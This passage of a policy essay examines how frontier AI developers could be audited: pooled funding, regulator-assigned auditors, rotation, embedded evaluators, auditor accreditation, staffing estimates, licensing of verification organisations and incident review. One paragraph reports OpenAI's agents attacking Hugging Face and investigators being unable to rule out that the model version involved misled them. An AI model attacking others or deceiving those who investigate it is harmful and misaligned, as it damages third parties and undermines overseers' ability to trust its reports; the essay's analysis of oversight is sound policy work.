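Under the bill, the developer would choose and pay the verifier, but the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. This is the closest any of these proposals comes to Gujarat's re-checks. It would be more useful if the department picked some reports to re-check at random, because otherwise a verifier might assume that only obviously suspicious ones would be re-checked.

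### Paying from a common pool

Pooled funding would stop a company from paying its own auditor. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to which developers would contribute in proportion to their investment in general-purpose AI. At a rate of 0.05%, a company with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion would pay about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large US companies pay for financial audits. The fund would both choose and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society.

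Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators. She compares the present system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Anthropic, an AI developer, has also endorsed pooled funding.

The history of credit ratings also shows how hard it is to change who pays. After the 2008 financial crisis, some US senators proposed that a public board assign a rating agency to each complex bond. Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, but the commission never adopted it, and issuers still choose and pay their raters.

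A pooled fund doesn't remove the companies' influence if they control it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, should provide the first money. Five contributing companies would all benefit from a fund that chose undemanding assessors, and any of them could threaten to leave. A compulsory levy, with no company representatives choosing the assessors, would solve both problems but would need a law. Money would probably not be the main constraint, since even $50 million a year would pay for dozens of audits at $1 million each, if there were enough qualified people to do them.

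The UK's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't need developers' fees to survive. But it relies on voluntary cooperation for much of its access to models, and a government can cut its budget or prefer not to embarrass a company it hopes will invest in the country. To stay independent of companies, its evaluators would then also need to be independent of ministers.

### Letting a regulator choose

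Assignment by a regulator is the remedy that most directly breaks the link between an auditor's findings and its next contract. Gujarat combined it with paying auditors from a pool, and both are needed. An assigned auditor that negotiates its fee with the company can still trade leniency for money, and an auditor paid from a pool may still want the company to pick it again.

Developers could reasonably object that the regulator might assign them an auditor who lacks the right expertise or works for a rival. As a compromise, the regulator could offer three approved auditors, let the developer reject one if it gives a reason, then choose randomly between the other two. This would let the developer avoid a conflict of interest without letting it pick its favourite auditor.

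Assigning auditors may also reduce cooperation. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to get support for deeper changes. A company may tell an auditor it invited about problems that an assigned auditor would have to find. Losing this cooperation matters more for improving a developer's practices than for checking whether it ran its promised tests, so a company could hire its own consultants for improvement and leave the public conclusion to an assigned auditor.

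### Cooling-off periods and rotation

Rules on payment don't cover individuals' careers. Koivula and Tlaie warn that evaluators may later take jobs at companies they assessed, and that people who come from AI companies often hold shares they can't sell for some time. If an evaluator owns $500,000 of a developer's shares and a harsh report might cut their value by 10%, she could lose $50,000 by writing it, whoever pays her salary.

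A cooling-off period would keep former employees off audits of their old company for a set time, and keep auditors from joining a company soon after assessing it. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked for a developer, so a four-year ban on all auditing would exclude much of the profession. A ban limited to the former employer would exclude far fewer people. A former OpenAI researcher could audit Google immediately, though she would first have to sell her OpenAI shares because the two companies compete. Someone barred from an audit who has knowledge that nobody else has could still advise the team. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use a similar rule, according to Bak-Coleman. A member of their guideline panels who has ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

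Job talks between an evaluator and the audited company need a stricter rule, because the hiring decision is still pending. An evaluator who starts such talks should leave the audit immediately. Disclosure alone tells readers that a conflict exists but doesn't help them correct for it.

Rotation limits how long an auditor and a company can work together. Listed companies in Britain must change their audit firm at least every 20 years, and US law makes the lead partner step aside after five. Koivula and Tlaie would make AI assessors rotate too. A new auditor will also look at the old one's work and may find what it missed.

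Rotating auditors loses the knowledge they have built up about a company. METR could ask more than two dozen detailed questions about Claude Opus 4.6 partly because it had already reviewed Anthropic's arguments about an earlier model, and a newcomer would have needed months to catch up. Rotating individuals every two or three years while keeping the organisation would preserve more of this knowledge. Because there are only a few capable evaluators, rotating organisations could also mean that the same three firms swap clients, each knowing that the others will soon review its work and that it will review theirs.

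### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to verify that they were slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC, and METR's staff started work at Anthropic the next month.

Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Cultural capture happens when inspectors come to share the outlook of the people they inspect, without any bribe or threat. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, said auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and end up reluctant to criticise people who have almost become friends. Both also distrust the company's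 right to redact. Amodei said Anthropic couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects decisions on redaction to be political and commercial, not technical.

Banking gives some support to their worry. Anthropic compares METR's staff to permanent bank inspectors, who have a mixed record. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its own supervision from David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University. He found that its staff had become too deferential to the banks they supervised, and one staff member told him that capture had set in within weeks. These inspectors worked for a public body, and the banks didn't choose them.

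The case for embedding auditors is that keeping them at a distance limits what they can learn. An auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared, as TÜV Rheinland's did at PIP. One who works there every day can notice that engineers have stopped using a safety check, or hear about a model that no document mentions. Chiodo himself argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, similarly writes in the post reproduced by ETV Bharat that reviewers with more access form a clearer picture and are better placed to draw attention to problems.

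Both arguments can be right, because closeness helps an auditor gather evidence and distance helps an auditor judge it. A company's evaluators could therefore work in two teams. The first would work in the company's offices, collect records and report everything it saw. The second would not socialize with the company's staff, and would decide what the evidence justified and sign the conclusion. The first team could still filter what it passed on, so the second would need the right to request original records and interview employees itself.

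Nuclear power offers a better model for the embedded team than banking does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at each operating power plant. They are federal employees whom the plant's owner can't dismiss, and the commission normally moves them to another site within seven years. Bak-Coleman thinks the forum's plan for embedded evaluators borrows from this system. But METR's place at Anthropic lacks the system's most important protection, because the company invited METR and no law requires it to renew the invitation.

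California may pass such a law. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend in November 2026 whether the state should require the developers of the most powerful AI systems to accept embedded evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A requirement that let each developer choose its evaluators would ensure that evaluators worked inside the company. To protect them after an unwelcome report, the state would also have to decide who could remove them.

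## Who would do the auditing, and who would check the auditors?

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but it hasn't assigned any agency to decide who qualifies. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". People at METR and elsewhere examine frontier models for a living, but they need no licence, and nobody routinely inspects their work.

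### The chain behind an audit

Suppose an audit firm reports in March 2028 that the fictional developer followed its framework, and in June a criminal uses the developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers. The value of the March audit depends on several other organisations. A standard-setter should have written down what adequate tests look like. An accreditor or licensing agency should have checked that the firm was competent to run them. A regulator should have read the report and had the power to act on it. After the attack, that regulator should receive an incident report, so that someone asks whether the auditor missed something.

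| Link in the chain | High-risk tools in the EU | Frontier developers in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setter | CEN and CENELEC have finished one important standard; others are in draft | No agreed safety standard, so auditors would mostly use the developer's own framework |
| Auditor | The vendor itself for most uses; notified bodies for some biometric systems and products | A small group of research organisations, plus accounting and security firms new to the work |
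| Accreditor or licensing agency | National authorities designate notified bodies | None yet; California has until 2028 to certify verifiers |
| Regulator | National authorities, some of them set up late, and the EU's AI Office | Illinois officials will receive redacted reports from 2028 |
| Incident channel | Starts with the high-risk rules in December 2027 | California's is running; New York's and Illinois's start later |

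SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the White House accord on AI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the six companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety.

The accord doesn't define who may do this work, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs an audit firm that would benefit from strict entry requirements, but the criticism is correct. A company with four weeks to find an auditor is also unlikely to be selective.

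### How many auditors are there?

There are many auditors for ordinary AI tools. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies selling AI assurance in Britain, which includes auditing, testing and related services. They employ about 12,500 people, an average of about 24 each, and added roughly £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this market.

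The British government couldn't tell how good AI assurance services were. Some organisations certify people's competence in AI assurance, but when the government published its roadmap, none of them was accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The government also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

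Few people can assess frontier models. The AI Evaluator Forum has 12 member organisations, and not all of them would want to work as auditors. METR, probably the best known, had only a few dozen staff in 2025.

The strongest public body is the UK's AI Security Institute, which had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started much smaller as the US AI Safety Institute, which Congress allowed up to $10 million for 2024. Neither body was set up to issue audit opinions on companies.

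Large accounting firms could do some of the audits, as they did for online platforms in the EU. Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", which according to Latham & Watkins includes experience employing or contracting with technical experts. So an accounting firm could sign the report and pay a group such as METR or SecureBio to test the models. But if three accounting firms all hired the same group, three apparently separate audits would share its blind spots.

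Accounting firms also have commercial ties to AI developers. PwC became OpenAI's first reseller in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to its roughly 470,000 staff. Illinois bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer, and a strict reading of that rule could exclude a firm that earns commission on the developer's products.

People with the right experience also change jobs quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, shows that three of its contributors had moved by the time it came out, one to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California emergency office that receives reports of AI incidents. An auditor from this small group may well be assessing a former colleague's work.

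In Europe, a vendor of biometric software may need an assessment by a notified body. Member states can designate one under the AI Act only after they have set up an authority to assess the candidates, and many were late to do so. The Commission lists designated bodies in a public database called NANDO. A vendor planning a launch for December 2027 should check it early, because a listed body may already have a queue.

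### A rough estimate of the work

The new US frontier laws would require few audits. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the Illinois act will cover "only a handful" of developers. The estimate below assumes eight, to allow for foreign companies whose models people in Illinois can use. For the FRONTIER Act, it assumes 15 large developers, six of them very large.

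The costs are from Brundage and colleagues, who estimate $1 million for a compliance audit and $5 million a year for continuous assessment by an IVO. The estimate also assumes that one specialist costs $400,000 a year, including salary, overheads and ordinary computing.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 8 | 15 | 6 |
| Cost for each, per year | $1 million | $1 million | $5 million |
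| Total per year | $8 million | $15 million | $30 million |
| Full-time specialists | 20 | 38 | 75 |

The two federal duties together would need about 113 specialists and $45 million a year. Companies of this size could afford that, but it would be much harder to find 113 people who understand frontier models, don't work for a developer and have no shares in one.

Every input to this estimate could be wrong. Illinois would need only four specialists if there were five developers and each had the cheapest kind of audit, at $300,000, but it would need 60 if there were 12 developers and each audit cost $2 million. One audit could probably satisfy both Illinois and the federal government, so some of the work would overlap.

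Computing could cost more than the estimate allows. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR investigated for six days and used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to read the records, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Investigating that one incident took 40% of the assumed price of an entire audit, though OpenAI provided the credits for free. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to go through more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

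The auditing work will also grow with the number of models. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection of about 30 models above the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If testing each model took five people 20 working days, 30 models would require about 14 specialists for a year and 200 would require about 91. Annual audits don't require this testing for every model, but an auditor who wanted to check a developer's results would have to do some of it.

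The 113 specialists would also need to cover different fields. Jefferson Public Radio reports that guidelines from the Center for Democracy & Technology list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety among the areas of expertise evaluators need. A firm with ten excellent cybersecurity experts would still need someone else to judge the biology tests. The guidelines also call for evaluators to examine incentives inside the company.

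### What happened with medical devices

The EU once made outside assessment of medical devices compulsory under new rules before it had enough assessors. It adopted a stricter Medical Device Regulation in 2017, partly in response to the PIP scandal. The outside assessors, called notified bodies, had to qualify again under the new rules, and manufacturers needed new certificates for devices already on sale. The EU postponed the start by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic, but only about 20 notified bodies had qualified by then.

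By October 2022 there were 36 notified bodies. They had received 8,120 applications from manufacturers and issued 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. The notified bodies estimated that at their current pace they would have issued about 7,000 new ones by then, a third of what manufacturers needed.

In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines because hospitals could otherwise have lost access to devices that nobody thought were dangerous. The new deadlines were the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, provided the manufacturer applied by May 2024. The number of notified bodies had risen to about 50 by 2025.

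Diagnostic tests, such as blood tests, had a similar problem. Under the old rules, manufacturers could assess most tests themselves, and only about 8% needed review by a notified body. The new regulation raised that share to about 80%. Only six notified bodies had qualified by 2021, and the EU postponed those deadlines too, first in 2022 and again in 2024.

A dozen frontier AI developers would need only a dozen audits, so they wouldn't create a queue of 21,000 certificates. The EU's rule for AI in medical devices, which takes effect in August 2028, is a closer parallel. The same notified bodies will then have to judge whether devices meet AI requirements, in the last months before many older devices need new certificates. A manufacturer of a scan-reading tool could wait a long time for its certificate even if its AI works perfectly.

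Supporters of mandates say that demand for audits will create a supply of auditors. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) argues that requiring outside assessment of general-purpose models would give new evaluators the certainty they need to enter the market. It adds that a developer could be exempt if it couldn't find a qualified assessor within four weeks. Critics such as BSA, a software trade group, want the auditing infrastructure in place before any mandate, according to MLex (2026).

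The medical device figures partly support both sides. More notified bodies qualified once manufacturers had to use them, but this took years, and the EU had to postpone its deadlines in the meantime. An audit mandate like Illinois's, which takes effect on a fixed date whether or not there are enough auditors, is therefore risky.

The FRONTIER Act handles this better, but not perfectly. Its assessment duty would start a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first IVO with room for a client, so one small IVO that could take on one developer would start the one-year countdown for all six developers. Congress's audit office would also report each year on the number of IVOs and their capacity, so legislators would at least have some warning of a shortage.

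### Checking the auditors

A system for checking auditors already exists for AI management certificates. The hiring-tool vendor can buy an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a certifier, and the certifier can seek accreditation from a national body such as UKAS in the UK or ANAB in the US. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI requirements to the general rules for certifiers, including what their auditors need to know and how much time they should spend on a client. The accreditor reviews files and watches auditors at work, and can suspend a certifier that does not meet the requirements.

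Accreditation works less well where nobody agrees on the method. The UK government considered accrediting AI assurance firms but decided that the market wasn't ready, because the firms' services vary so much and standards are still emerging. It also worried that certifying particular audit methods could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. It chose to start with individual professionals, and asked a group of professional and standards bodies to write a code of ethics and a list of the skills they need. That is a sensible order for a new profession, but it won't produce licensed frontier auditors by January 2028.

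In financial auditing, a regulator inspects the auditors' files. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after the Enron scandal. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors check a sample of completed audits to see whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed.

In 2024 inspectors of financial audits found that the auditor had done too little work in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms the rate was 20%, down from 26%. These figures probably overstate the problem, because inspectors choose many audits for their difficulty, and a company's accounts may be correct even if the auditor did too little work. But financial auditors have exams, licences, detailed standards and a century of practice. The first frontier AI auditors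 will have none of these, so their failure rate could easily be higher, and nobody would know without inspections.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had a budget of about $400 million in 2025 because it oversees the auditors of thousands of companies. An equivalent for frontier AI would be much smaller. If one hour of inspection covered five hours of audit work, 23 inspectors could review every audit file that the FRONTIER Act would produce, for about $9 million a year.

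### Licences

The bill before Congress doesn't create such an inspectorate, but the July House version would let the Commerce Department demand an IVO's supporting files as well as its reports. Licence applicants would have to submit details of their methods, subcontractors and staff's technical qualifications. The department could form expert panels to advise on particular risks.

The department would have to revoke a licence if the IVO misled it, departed significantly from its plan, lost its independence or used methods that technology had made obsolete. The same would apply if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. The IVO could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to make it. This defence would give IVOs a strong reason to document the problems they find.

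Losing its licence would be almost the only punishment an IVO could face. The bill would shield a licensed IVO from lawsuits over catastrophes unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This is understandable, since no insurer would cover an assessor for $1 trillion of damage. But a careless IVO would risk only its licence, and the bill sets no fine for an IVO that knowingly misleads the government.

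A regulator whose only penalty is closing an IVO may also hesitate to use it. If three IVOs serve two developers each, closing one leaves two developers without an assessor. US prosecutors faced a similar choice in 2005, when KPMG admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters. Arthur Andersen's collapse had already reduced the big five accounting firms to four, and the government settled with KPMG instead of taking it to trial. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a ban on taking new clients, would be easier to impose.

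The licensing rules cover only IVOs. Under both the federal bill and the Illinois act, firms that check whether a developer followed its own framework would need "demonstrated competence" but no licence. In practice, the developer would decide whether its auditor was competent, and a court might review that decision years later.

### California's plans

Two California laws that Governor Newsom signed in September set rules for AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028, according to TNW. AB 1405 creates a public registry for auditors who check AI systems against state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analysis describes an earlier version that also provided for public reports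 of misconduct by auditors.

The registry could matter more for the hiring-tool vendor than for the frontier developer, because it is meant to list auditors for ordinary compliance work. An employer could use it to rule out a firm with no standing. But registration is weaker than a licence, because the public mainly learns from it who is offering the service.

The state's expert group reported in mid-November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces its main recommendations, including state-set baseline standards and mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke the licences of IVOs that lost their independence or expertise, and should consider assigning evaluations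 to auditors itself. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that IVOs would also give regulators their unredacted findings. This would fix one of the main weaknesses of the Illinois act.

None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will soon replace Newsom.

The group recommends a surcharge on audit fees to help fund CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project, but this looks misdirected. If the fees came to $45 million a year, as in the federal estimate above, a 10% surcharge would raise $4.5 million. That is little for a computing centre, but it would pay for about 11 people to inspect the auditors.

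### When an incident shows that an audit was wrong

An incident doesn't always mean the auditor failed. In the hospital example, the auditor might have tested the model's safeguards badly in March, the developer might have loosened a filter in May, or the developer's framework might never have mentioned attacks on hospitals. An investigator would need the auditor's working papers and the developer's change records to determine which happened. According to DLA Piper, Illinois requires the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so at least the report should survive.

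The investigator must also hear about the incident. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the expert group would cut this to 48 hours. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours and also let members of the public report incidents confidentially. Public reports would help when the developer doesn't recognise an incident or would rather not report it.

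After an incident, no US law in force requires anyone to reopen the audit. The federal bill comes closest, because the Commerce Department could order a new assessment and revoke the licence of an IVO that had wrongly approved the model. California's expert group proposes an investigation by the state's emergency office after every emergency shutdown order, with updated safety guidance. Shutdowns should be very rare, so a better rule would cover every critical incident at an audited developer. An investigator who hadn't worked on the audit would compare what happened with the auditor's conclusions and publish the result.

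A panel of 60 independent scientific experts, appointed in June 2026, may also send the European Commission a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert activates the Commission's powers to investigate. The panel can act on a risk before an incident happens, but it has no duty to review outside evaluators' work.

### Private auditors or public inspectors?

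Illinois, California and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have all chosen private auditors. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield set out the theory in a 2019 paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Under their proposal, the government would set the acceptable level of risk and license private regulators, and each developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check whether they achieved the required results. Hadfield was one of the four members of California's expert group.

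The practical case for private auditors is strong. They can offer salaries closer to what developers pay than a government can, and they can hire in weeks, while a government may take a year. Several firms with different methods are more likely to notice different problems. A government can also withdraw a bad firm's licence more easily than it can close a bad agency.

But competition improves quality only if customers want quality, and a developer may prefer a lenient regulator, as Gujarat's factories preferred lenient auditors. The government can correct this only by measuring results. It could do that for hiring tools. But for catastrophic risk, a careless assessor and a careful one could both go ten years without a disaster, so the government couldn't tell them apart that way.

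Public inspectors don't depend on developers for business. They can use legal powers to demand records, compare several companies at once, and share findings between governments. Some can also see classified information, which private evaluators often can't. A tester has to know the right answers to judge whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are dangerously accurate, so Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on this problem.

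The UK's AI Security Institute is good evidence against the usual objection that governments can't hire the people they would need. In 2025, its technical staff was about as large as the 113 specialists that the FRONTIER Act might need, and its budget of nearly $90 million was about twice the estimated cost. The objection is stronger in the United States, where federal pay limits are low by AI industry standards. Political control is another risk. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and changed its mission in 2025, and an inspectorate could lose its independence just as quickly.

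A proposed California ballot measure would go furthest towards the public model, with a state commission to regulate frontier AI companies. The commission could fine them up to 20% of their California revenue, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. A single state would struggle to staff it, but the fines would be large enough for developers to take seriously.

The better choice depends partly on how many companies need checking. Thousands of vendors sell hiring tools and similar software, and no government will employ enough people to audit them all, so private firms with accreditation and spot checks are the realistic option. Perhaps 15 companies would fall under the FRONTIER Act. A government could inspect all of them itself, or let licensed firms do the first assessment and have its own staff repeat part of each one. The second arrangement would need fewer officials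 and would still work if some of the private firms did poor audits.
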